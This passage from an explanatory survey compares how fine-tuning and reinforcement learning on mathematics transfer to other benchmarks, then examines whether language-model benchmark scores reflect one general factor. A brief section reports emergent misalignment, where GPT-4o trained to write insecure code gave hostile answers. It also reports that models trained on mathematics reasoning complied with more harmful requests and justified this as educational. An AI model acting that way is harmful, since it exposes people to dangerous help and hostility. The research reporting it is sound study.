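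| Test | Before | Fine-tuned | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
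| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The RL copy improved on all 12 tests, although it had trained only on mathematics. The fine-tuned copy improved almost as much on three of the mathematics tests, but it got worse at programming and on all four tests in the last group, which Huan and colleagues call non-reasoning tasks.

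To compare models that improved by different amounts at mathematics, they defined a transfer index. For a group of $n$ tests, with scores $b_i$ before training and $a_i$ after it, the average relative gain is

$$G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{a_i}{b_i} - 1\right),$$

and the index is that gain as a percentage of the gain in mathematics:

$$\text{transfer index} = 100 \times \frac{G_{\text{group}}}{G_{\text{mathematics}}}.$$

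The RL copy's relative gains on the four non-reasoning tests were 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, which average 0.52. Its average relative gain in mathematics was 1.76, so its index is 29. The fine-tuned copy's index for the same tests is −41.

A single test with a low starting score can dominate the index. CoQA accounts for 88 percent of the RL copy's non-reasoning gain because 18 points is a large relative improvement on a starting score of 10. Without CoQA, the index falls from 29 to about 5. The planning test likewise dominates the index for the other reasoning tasks. Huan and colleagues report indices of 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for fine-tuning on those tasks, though the scores in the table give about 84 and 86. Without the planning test, the indices drop to 15 and roughly zero, so RL still comes out ahead, but by much less than its high index might suggest.

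The index is also larger when the gain in mathematics is small. A third copy, fine-tuned on solutions the teacher generated without its long reasoning, rose only from 13 to 16 percent on AIME 2024. Its index for other reasoning tasks is 741.5, the highest in the study.

Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for 15 more models, 14 of them trained by other groups. All nine fine-tuned models got worse on the non-reasoning tasks, with indices from −3 to −166, while five of the six RL models improved. Eight of the nine fine-tuned models still gained on other reasoning tasks. These models differ in starting points and training data, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled comparison, but they show that the losses were common among fine-tuned models.

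### Long solutions and longer training

The length of the solutions was one possible reason for the losses. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, fine-tuned one version of Mistral-7B on conversations alone and another on conversations plus an equal number of short mathematics solutions. Adding the solutions raised the model's score on school word problems from 40.7 to 72.4 percent. Its scores rose slightly on two of eight general reasoning tests and fell by 1 to 3 points on each of the other six.

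Training on long solutions, in which the writer checks steps and corrects mistakes, worked much better. LIMO, a version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on only 817 mathematics examples, had relative gains over its starting model of 10.2 percent on GPQA and 11.8 percent on a test of logical reasoning. RL on mathematics also helped with other subjects. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training on short solutions mostly fails to generalise. But solution length was not the only difference, because the long-solution models were also more than four times as large as Mistral-7B and started from a newer model.

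In April 2026, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, proposed that fine-tuning had often failed because researchers stopped too early. They used the same starting model as Huan and colleagues, with 20,480 long solutions from the same teacher. One pass through the data gave roughly the familiar result, a large improvement in mathematics with small gains or losses elsewhere. They then trained for eight passes and tested the model along the way. These are averages of three runs:

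| Training steps | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per IFEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 3,700 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 28,300 |
| 80 (one pass) | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 8,900 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 3,800 |

Programming and instruction-following skills collapsed early in training but later rose above their starting levels. Huan and colleagues trained for one and a half passes through the data, so a longer run might have reduced some of the losses they found.

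Repeating examples also helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of steps and the same batch size, eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave 59.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8 percent for one pass through 20,000. But the smallest model that Ren and colleagues trained, with 1.7 billion weights, gained little or got worse on every test, even with longer training.

They also ran the comparison of solution length that Zhou and colleagues' models could not provide, with the same starting model and, except for the number game, the same problems:

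| Training solutions | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Teacher's solutions with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Same solutions with the long reasoning removed | 82.4 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Solutions written by people | 74.8 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| A number game, with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

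Training on long reasoning gave the best results on all three reasoning tests, including MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. Training on the teacher's short solutions also improved every score in the table, so transfer did not require long reasoning for this model. Training on solutions written by people lowered every score, including the mathematics score.

### Who writes the solutions, and how many

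Comparisons between fine-tuning and RL usually give both methods the same problems, but a fine-tuned model sees one solution per problem while a model in RL learns from eight or more attempts. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of solutions and which model generated them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and averaged its scores on 12 tests of general reasoning outside mathematics. One set of solutions came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and the other from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had already trained with RL.

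The last column below leaves out MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, MMLU-Pro+.

| Training, with at most one solution per problem for fine-tuning | All 12 tests | The other ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| Fine-tuning on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the RL copy's solutions | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| Fine-tuning on a mixture, 70% from the RL copy | 40.1 | 44.5 |

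On ten of the twelve tests, every kind of training helped, and the mixture was almost level with RL. In the full averages, fine-tuning on the stronger model's solutions appears to have barely transferred, mostly because the model trained that way did badly on the other two tests. It scored 1.1 percent on one of them, MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would score about 10 percent. Losing some knowledge would not make a model do worse than guessing, so it was probably failing to give its answers in the form that the scoring program expected.

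Hou and colleagues then fine-tuned on as many attempts as RL had used, about 138,000. Nearly three quarters of these had wrong final answers, though two language models judged the reasoning in most of a sample of them to be largely sound. The model fine-tuned on the RL copy's attempts now averaged 43.7 on the 12 tests, matching RL within the margin of error. Training on a mixture with 10 percent of the attempts from Qwen3-14B gave an average of 44.4, and training on Qwen3-14B's attempts alone gave 36.7.

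They conclude that fine-tuning can generalise better than RL. The evidence for "better" is weak, since the lead is 0.6 points, each average has a standard error of about 0.4, and they trained each model only once. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture led RL by 0.1 points. Also, 90 percent of the best training data came from a model produced by RL, so it is hard to call the result a win over RL. The result does count against the idea that learning from written solutions necessarily leads to memorisation.

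In a smaller comparison using the same problems and number of updates, Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat RL on all five reasoning tests, with mixed results elsewhere. But they did not match the total computation, and RL is sensitive to the choice of reward, so a different RL set-up might have won.

### Forgetting, unfamiliar text, habits and answer formats

In Ren and colleagues' experiment, more training on mathematics restored skills that the model had lost earlier in the same training. Forgetting is the simplest explanation for such losses, since training changes weights that older skills depend on, and training on mathematics does nothing to protect the ability to write programs. But more mathematics should not have restored skills that were gone. At the low point, answers on the instruction test averaged 28,300 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so many of them probably ran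 out of room. The model had started to imitate long reasoning before it could finish it. This explains temporary losses better than permanent ones, and the model trained on solutions written by people showed little or no recovery.

Training a model on text unlike its own output may do more lasting harm. Huan and colleagues measured how far each trained copy's word probabilities had moved from those of the starting model, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On the instruction test, the divergence was 0.283 for the copy fine-tuned on solutions without long reasoning and 0.019 for the RL copy. In one example, a resignation email, training had changed the ranking of 158 of the words written by the copy fine-tuned on long reasoning, including "Wait" and "Alternatively", and 14 of those written by the RL copy.

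Large changes and lost skills could still have a common cause, such as a higher learning rate. Hou and colleagues' experiment is more direct, because they changed which model wrote the solutions and kept the number of solutions the same. With the larger datasets, switching from Qwen3-14B to the RL copy raised the average by 7 points. Some of that gain may come from what the RL copy had learned, not only from its familiar style. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which training on solutions paraphrased by a language model could work better than training on solutions written by people, even when the paraphrases contained errors. But transfer is still possible with unfamiliar text. Ren and colleagues got similar gains when they replaced the teacher with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a different company.

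The gains also need an explanation, since mathematics problems contain almost nothing about biology or Python. One possible explanation is that models learn reusable habits, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. Ren and colleagues tested this idea with Countdown, the number game in their table. To make 42 from 3, 5 and 9, a player might try 9 × 3 + 5, get 32, go back and try 9 × 5 − 3. The game requires no mathematics beyond arithmetic, yet training on it raised Qwen3-14B-Base's MATH500 score by 13.7 points and its programming score by 6.3. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that is weaker at reasoning, gained 4.5 points at programming but less than one point on MATH500. How much the habits help seems to depend partly on what a model already knows.

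Longer answers cannot explain the gains, because Ren and colleagues' model did worst on most tests when its answers were longest. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests five skills separately: calculating, listing all cases, simulating a process, recalling facts, and finding a planted mistake in a solution. Fine-tuned models often did very well at calculating or finding mistakes but fell below the starting model at simulating and listing. RL models performed more evenly across the five skills. Learning to check answers therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's other reasoning skills improve.

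Answer formats can make a model appear to gain or lose ability. Huan and colleagues' fine-tuned copy scored 2.3 percent on HaluEval, a test of yes-or-no questions on which random answers would score about 50 percent. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model for one pass on similar solutions and measured 76.0 percent on a sample of the same test. The gap is much more likely to come from a difference in how the models gave their answers, or in how those answers were parsed, than from one model entirely losing the ability to spot invented facts while the other kept it.

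Gains from a very low starting score are similarly suspect. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2 percent on MMLU-Pro before training, about what guessing would give, and 45.7 percent after RL. Part of that rise may come from learning to finish with a clearly marked answer, which mathematics training rewards directly. This objection applies less to programming scores, because a program has to pass its tests.

### Changes in conduct

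Narrow training can also affect how a model behaves outside the trained task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

Training on harmless mathematics can also weaken a model's refusals. Ren and colleagues found that all three models they tested complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on long mathematics solutions. Training on the same solutions without the long reasoning produced a much smaller increase. The models trained on long reasoning often justified answering, for example by stating that the request was for educational purposes. A simple text search found this pattern in 67 percent of one model's responses, compared with 6 percent before training.

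These changes appear in subjects far from the one used in training, but they are changes in conduct, meaning what a model tends to do. Ability is what it can do when given the best prompt. A model that stops refusing to explain something dangerous may have been able to explain it all along. Only a change in ability is evidence about whether training on mathematics makes a model better at other work.

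### A new skill or better use of old ones

Gains in reasoning can also come from either a new skill or better use of an existing one. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in a single attempt from 5 percent to 60 percent. Given 100 attempts, the untrained model would have had a 99.4 percent chance of solving it at least once, so it could already find the solution. Researchers compare success over $k$ attempts, called pass@k, to tell the two kinds of gain apart.

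Several of the results above suggest that the models got better at using what they already knew. LIMO could not have learned much science from 817 mathematics problems. Number puzzles raised mathematics scores much more in models that were already good at mathematics, and the smallest model gained almost nothing from solutions that greatly improved a larger one. RL can reward only what the model already produces. In all of these studies, pretraining had supplied the knowledge, and training on mathematics may have taught the models to apply it more carefully.

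Research on pass@k has not settled whether RL extends the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues, cited by Hou and colleagues, argue that it only makes correct solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues object that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which inflates the score of the model before RL. When they required the reasoning to be correct too, they found that RL did extend the range. Liu and colleagues report that prolonged RL produced strategies the starting model could not reach. Sun and colleagues found that RL-trained models could combine skills they had learned but remained weak on problems that required a fundamentally different approach.

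The two possibilities are also less distinct than they sound. Suppose a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 10 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, it will solve the problem once in 100,000 attempts, so RL with 16 attempts would almost never have a correct solution to reward. Training on easier problems that need only one of the steps could raise its accuracy on each step to 90 percent, and it would then solve the full problem 59 percent of the time. The model would have gained a practically new ability by getting better at steps it could already sometimes do.

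Fine-tuning can teach the model a step that it never took itself, because the teacher's solution contains the step. RL alone could not have done this. It is harder to tell whether the model can then use the step in physics or programming, because the pretraining data may already have included it in another form.

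## Whether scores on many benchmarks reflect one general ability

Training experiments follow a single model through a change, while other evidence comes from comparing many finished models. Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when one tests science and the other programming. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago, and many explain it by general intelligence. The pattern in language models is at least as strong, but it could arise without any general ability.

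### Correlations and the first component

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and proposed that a single factor, *g*, was responsible. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and say that a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in those scores.

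Principal component analysis condenses a table of correlations into a few numbers. It first rescales the scores on each benchmark to a variance of 1. The first component is the weighted sum of these rescaled scores that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Each later component is chosen the same way from the variation that remains.

Suppose 17 benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.73, the median that the research group Epoch AI found. Every benchmark then gets the same weight, 1/√17, and the weighted sum has a variance of 1 + 16 × 0.73, or 12.68. The total variance of 17 rescaled benchmarks is 17, so the first component's share is

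$$\frac{1 + 16 \times 0.73}{17} \approx 0.75.$$

If every pair of $K$ benchmarks has the same positive correlation $r$, the first principal component explains a share $(1 + (K-1)r)/K$ of the variance, which approaches $r$ as $K$ grows. With 17 benchmarks, for example, the first component explains about 74 percent of the variance when the other 16 explain 1.6 percent each. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of stating that the average correlation is high.

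Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis, but it splits each benchmark's variation into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part unique to that benchmark, and describes only the shared part. Even random data produce a largest factor, so researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in nearly all random datasets of the same size.

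A general factor describes differences between models and contains no information about their absolute performance. Adding 10 points to every score would leave it unchanged, and a group of poor models can have as strong a general factor as a group of excellent ones.

### Five measurements

Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They found a general factor in the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning, as well as a smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading.

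In Epoch AI's data, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The subject of a test therefore made little difference to how closely its scores correlated with those on other tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to a wider set of benchmarks.

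Three analyses used other samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the same firm's July 2026 leaderboard and counted each reasoning setting of a model separately. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and 19 of them had scores on all five main benchmarks.

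| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance for the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

(The 66 percent is the figure that Krakauer gives for Ilić and Gignac's study.)

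### Why the shares differ

How strongly benchmark scores correlate depends most on the range of models tested. The same was true of image networks, whose scores correlated much more strongly when the weakest networks were included. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2 to the first reasoning models, and scores on every benchmark rise with release date. After Krakauer subtracted the score expected for each model's release date, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent.

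The choice of benchmarks matters too. Epoch AI's newer set includes video questions, games and operating a computer, which have less in common than five tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. Many models had no scores on many of these benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models.

Statistical methods explain some of the rest. Zhu reports that Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests had a mean correlation of 0.73, which would give a first component that accounts for about 75 percent of the variance. Their general factor accounts for less, probably because factor analysis excludes variation specific to a single test and their knowledge-and-reading factor accounts for some of the shared variation. In Zhu's data, the general factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the shared variation. Keeping only one row per model raised that to 90.2 percent,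 and using ranks instead of scores raised it to 94.5 percent.

A figure of 90 percent in one study and 50 percent in another is therefore no evidence that the models in the first study were more general. These figures also don't show that language models are more general than people, because human studies don't mix test-takers as far apart in ability as Llama 2 and a reasoning model.

### Whether the general factor has weakened

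Krakauer also looked at models released close together, where the time trend has little effect. On five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 percent among those from April to September 2024. On a set of four benchmarks, it accounted for 64 percent among later models, including the reasoning models. Krakauer's explanation is that the laboratories at first all built larger versions of the same kind of model and later began to specialise.

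The samples are too small to establish this. The two periods compared on five benchmarks have seven models each, and the last period has four. With seven models, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.97. By late 2024 the best models were also close to full marks on some of the older tests. This narrows the differences between them and can lower a correlation even if no model has specialised. Parallel analysis did not confirm a second factor in any period with enough models to run it.

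In a further argument for specialisation, Krakauer removes the first component from the scores of all 19 models and finds that 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks are then negative. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off between skills. But removing the first component produces negative correlations by itself. If $K$ benchmarks are all equally correlated, every pair has a correlation of $-1/(K-1)$ after the removal. For five benchmarks that is −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24. The differences between pairs may still be meaningful. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated at 0.59, while school arithmetic and the same science test had a correlation of −0.80.

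### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the strong correlations to place models on a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index assigns each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is an S-shaped function of the difference between capability and difficulty, which can be written as

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

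where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the equation for ImageNet accuracy. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

The method can compare models that have never been evaluated on the same benchmark. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have slope 2. A model that scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark has a capability of 1. Another that scores 12 percent on the hard benchmark has a capability of 2, so it is the stronger model. The two difficulties are comparable because other models have been evaluated on both benchmarks. A single benchmark can distinguish models only while their scores stay well away from 0 and 100 percent, so an index that combines benchmarks in this way is useful for following progress over several years.

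The index is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model, which Epoch AI calls an over-simplification. Its correlations with individual benchmarks vary widely, from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some correlation is inevitable because Epoch AI calculates the index from those same benchmarks. A model with a high index has done well on the kinds of tests included, but the index alone doesn't explain why it did well on so many of them.

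### One ability, or many that improve together

Epoch AI gives two possible explanations, "deep" and "contingent", for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In the deep case, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability raises performance on all of them. In the contingent case, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities.

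Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. Suppose each score is the sum of a time trend $T$, which is the same for every benchmark, and a separate skill $S$, which is unrelated to a model's other skills. If the trend has a variance of 3 across the sample and each skill has a variance of 1, any two benchmarks have a correlation of

$$\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(S)} = \frac{3}{3 + 1} = 0.75.$$

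If seventeen benchmarks each tested a separate skill but their scores followed a common trend, the first component could still explain 76 percent of the variance, about what researchers find in practice. The trend might come from the number of months that developers have spent on each skill separately.

In this example, subtracting the time trend would reduce every correlation to zero, but in real data it doesn't. The average correlation in Krakauer's sample fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. Zhu found that adjusting for release date lowered the general factor's share of the shared variation from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the 95 percent interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 points. Zhu also cites a study by Ryan Kearns in which adjusting for model size instead lowered the mean correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

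The correlation that remains after subtracting the trend over time does not prove a common ability either. Among models released in the same month, those from richer companies may have had more work put into every skill, so funding could explain the correlation as time does in the example. Subtracting the trend can also remove part of the ability that researchers are looking for, if general ability has grown over the years.

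Other explanations fall between these two extremes. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 independent small abilities and each test uses a random 75 of them. Two tests then have about 56 abilities in common, and their correlation is 56/75, or about 0.75. Improving one small ability would raise scores on about three quarters of the tests, even though no single ability is behind all of them.

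### Evidence from size, and from the variation left over

Experiments in which a developer changes only one thing can separate these explanations better than correlations can. Ilić and Gignac describe one in which Google tested versions of its PaLM 2 model with 3.9 to 16.1 billion weights on 27 benchmarks. Performance rose with size, although not evenly on every test. The improvement did not require separate work on each skill, which counts against the strict contingent explanation. However, size could raise scores on many benchmarks without improving a common ability, because a larger network may have room for more separate skills.

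Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found a similar division in the answers of more than 4,000 models to questions from six benchmarks. They compared six structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size. The instruction-following factor did not, but it was much higher in models trained on examples of instructions and responses. Those models also tended to have a lower factor for MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories, though this association was much less consistent. Size therefore seems to improve many skills at once, while later training improves particular skills and may weaken others.

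Epoch AI's second component gives positive weight to office tasks and operating a computer, and negative weight to video questions and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the pattern matches Anthropic's Claude models. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and other agentic work, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI regards this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. The evidence is slight because the component barely exceeds what random data would produce.

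Zhu tested more directly whether one number is enough, using 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customers. Zhu found only one factor using parallel analysis, so by that test the work benchmarks do not measure anything separate. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four work benchmarks, a plain average of the others accounted for 77 percent of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. Three factors also did better on the remaining eight benchmarks. The average did better with prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods fitted less well.

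Zhu concludes that the set contains some structure that one index misses. That is likely, but the gain of 4 points slightly overstates the evidence for it. Even if there were only one ability, three factors could predict better than a plain average, because they let the prediction give less weight to noisier benchmarks. The main result is that a model's average score on science questions, coding and reading long documents gives most of the information needed to predict its score on office work, at least for models and benchmarks like these.

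Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations with a benchmark unlike anything in the models' training. Haznitrama and colleagues tried something close to this with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a grid of shapes. Among ten models, scores on the picture version correlated only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, and the result doesn't show whether such puzzles measure reasoning. When the researchers combined the matrices with two other psychological tests, the correlation with the standard benchmarks was 0.86.

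### Abilities that factor analysis cannot detect

The ADeLe Team, whose system describes tasks and models in terms of 18 abilities, raises the more basic objection that factor analysis can find an ability only if the models in the sample differ in it. If every model can read English and none can run a project for a month, neither ability produces variation in the scores, so neither appears as a factor. If the next generation of models differs in the ability to run projects, a new factor would appear even though the nature of that ability had not changed. The method is safer in psychology because the structure of people's abilities stays fairly stable over the years.

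They also object that the tests cover too little. Some published analyses have found one factor and others three, while a study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks that Zhu cites found eight. The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement mainly to changing models and narrow sets of benchmarks. Zhu adds that the result depends as much on the rule for when to stop counting factors as on the data.

ADeLe avoids the problem by fixing its abilities in advance, among them attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. A written scale defines how much of each ability a question demands. The team builds a profile of each model from how often it succeeds at each level of demand, then compares the profile with the demands of new questions to predict whether the model will answer them correctly. They tested the predictions for 15 models on tasks not used to build the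 profiles, pairing a question the model got right with one it got wrong. ADeLe gave the question the model got right a higher chance of success in 73 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The same scales suggest why benchmarks with different names correlate. The team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those their questions require. The best benchmark scored 40 percent on the team's measure of agreement, and nine scored zero. For instance, a set of science questions may require a lot of mathematics, and a test of reasoning about dates may require a lot of general knowledge. Thomson's explanation depends on this kind of overlap.

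The objection is a sound warning against concluding that models have only one ability, but it does not refute the general factor. Language models could have one to three abilities and still show "jagged" performance, excelling at one task and doing poorly at a similar one, though the ADeLe Team considers it inconsistent to believe both. If 17 benchmarks correlate at 0.73, the general component leaves about a quarter of each benchmark's variance unexplained. A model that is average overall will then be at least one standard deviation above or below average on roughly one of the 17. Listing 18 abilities also does not show that developers have to improve them separately, because a model's levels on all 18 may rise together.

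### Uneven preparation for the test

Some of the variation outside the general factor comes from how well training prepared each model for the tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, call this problem training on the test task. Training text that merely resembles the test is enough to cause it, even without cheating.

Suppose that without special preparation, model A would score 55 percent on both a mathematics and a reading benchmark, and model B would score 60 percent on both. A's training data includes many problems like those in the mathematics benchmark, which raises its mathematics score to 65. The two benchmarks now rank the models differently, with A ahead in mathematics and B ahead in reading. If both models then practise on the same mathematics problems, B may rise to 72 in mathematics and A only to 67, because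 A had already learned most of what they cover, and both benchmarks would then rank B higher.

Zhang and colleagues tried this remedy, which they call train-before-test, on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training examples, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then tested each one on the matching benchmark. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half the pairs.

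| | Tested as released | Tested after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average tau between NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| First component, all models | 70% | 86% |

Two benchmarks ranked about 24 percent of model pairs in opposite orders before the fine-tuning and 12 percent after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Within the Qwen family, the share of variance explained by the first principal component reached 93 percent.

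A wide range of models cannot explain the improvement, because the same models were tested before and after fine-tuning. The improvement suggests that much apparent specialisation is preparation. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which was too new to be in their training data. For models that had only been pretrained, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the rankings.

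The result concerns potential, meaning what a model can do after fine-tuning, which may be more one-dimensional than the uneven performance users get from a model as released. The sample also included GPT-2 and a model with 70 million weights, which score below other models on almost any test, and it included no model with more than 14 billion weights. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and Zhang and colleagues had excluded six on which fine-tuning had odd effects, such as failing to improve many of the models. The first component also rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining, so it may reflect a common cause of many skills rather than a single skill.

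### Preparation by reinforcement learning

Train-before-test needs training examples, which many newer benchmarks lack. Examples from elsewhere are a poor substitute. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 solutions from each of several collections, and its score on the MATH500 problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They therefore replaced fine-tuning with two rounds of RL:

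1. The model practises on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. The model answers the test questions many times, without access to the correct answers, and gets a reward whenever its answer matches its own most common one.

The second round works because a model's wrong answers often differ from one another. If the model gets a problem right in 40 percent of attempts and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10 percent of the time, the most common answer is the right one, and training makes it more frequent. If the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake.

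This method also made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agree. Wang and Heckel then applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other groups had trained further to improve its reasoning. The published scores of those versions were 27 points higher on average than the original model's. The gap almost disappeared after every model had gone through both rounds. The main exception was a version trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. That version kept its lead over the original model.

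Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. Their experiment does show that the base model could reach similar scores without any new solutions to learn from. But "familiarity" doesn't describe everything the second round does. A model that goes from solving a problem in 40 percent of attempts to solving it nearly every time has become more reliable as well as more familiar with the answer format. Models trained on half of the MATH500 questions did almost equally well on the other half, so the gains did not come from memorising the test. The gap may have closed partly because the base model received a short version of the training that the others had already had.

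### Diverse tasks or a stable ranking

Developers who want a single ranking of models face a trade-off that Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt described in 2024: the more varied the tasks, the less stable the combined ranking. A simple calculation shows a related effect for averages of scores. If $K$ benchmarks have correlation $r$, their average correlates with the average of another $K$ benchmarks of the same kind at

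$$\frac{Kr}{1 + (K-1)r}.$$

When the average correlation between benchmarks is $r = 0.73$, average scores on two comparable sets of 17 benchmarks correlate at 0.98, so the choice of set hardly matters. But each benchmark then adds little that the others have not already measured. When $r = 0.1$, each benchmark adds much more, but the correlation between the two averages falls to 0.65, and a different choice of equally reasonable benchmarks would often put a different model first.

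Some researchers welcome differences between benchmark rankings, since a user who needs mathematics can consult the mathematics benchmark and ignore the rest. Zhang and colleagues reply that even benchmarks for the same skill often rank models differently. The two mathematics benchmarks in their study had a rank correlation (tau) of only 0.55 before fine-tuning and 0.84 after it. They add that developers can't afford to build a separate model for every use.

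The top of a ranking is the least stable part because the leading models have similar scores. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models on a leaderboard after separating the general factor from the effects of particular benchmarks and adjusting for who had submitted each model and how it had been tuned. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the original. About 90 percent of the models originally in the top 1 percent stayed in the top 10 percent, but only one stayed in the top 1 percent.

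## How general reasoning is defined and tested

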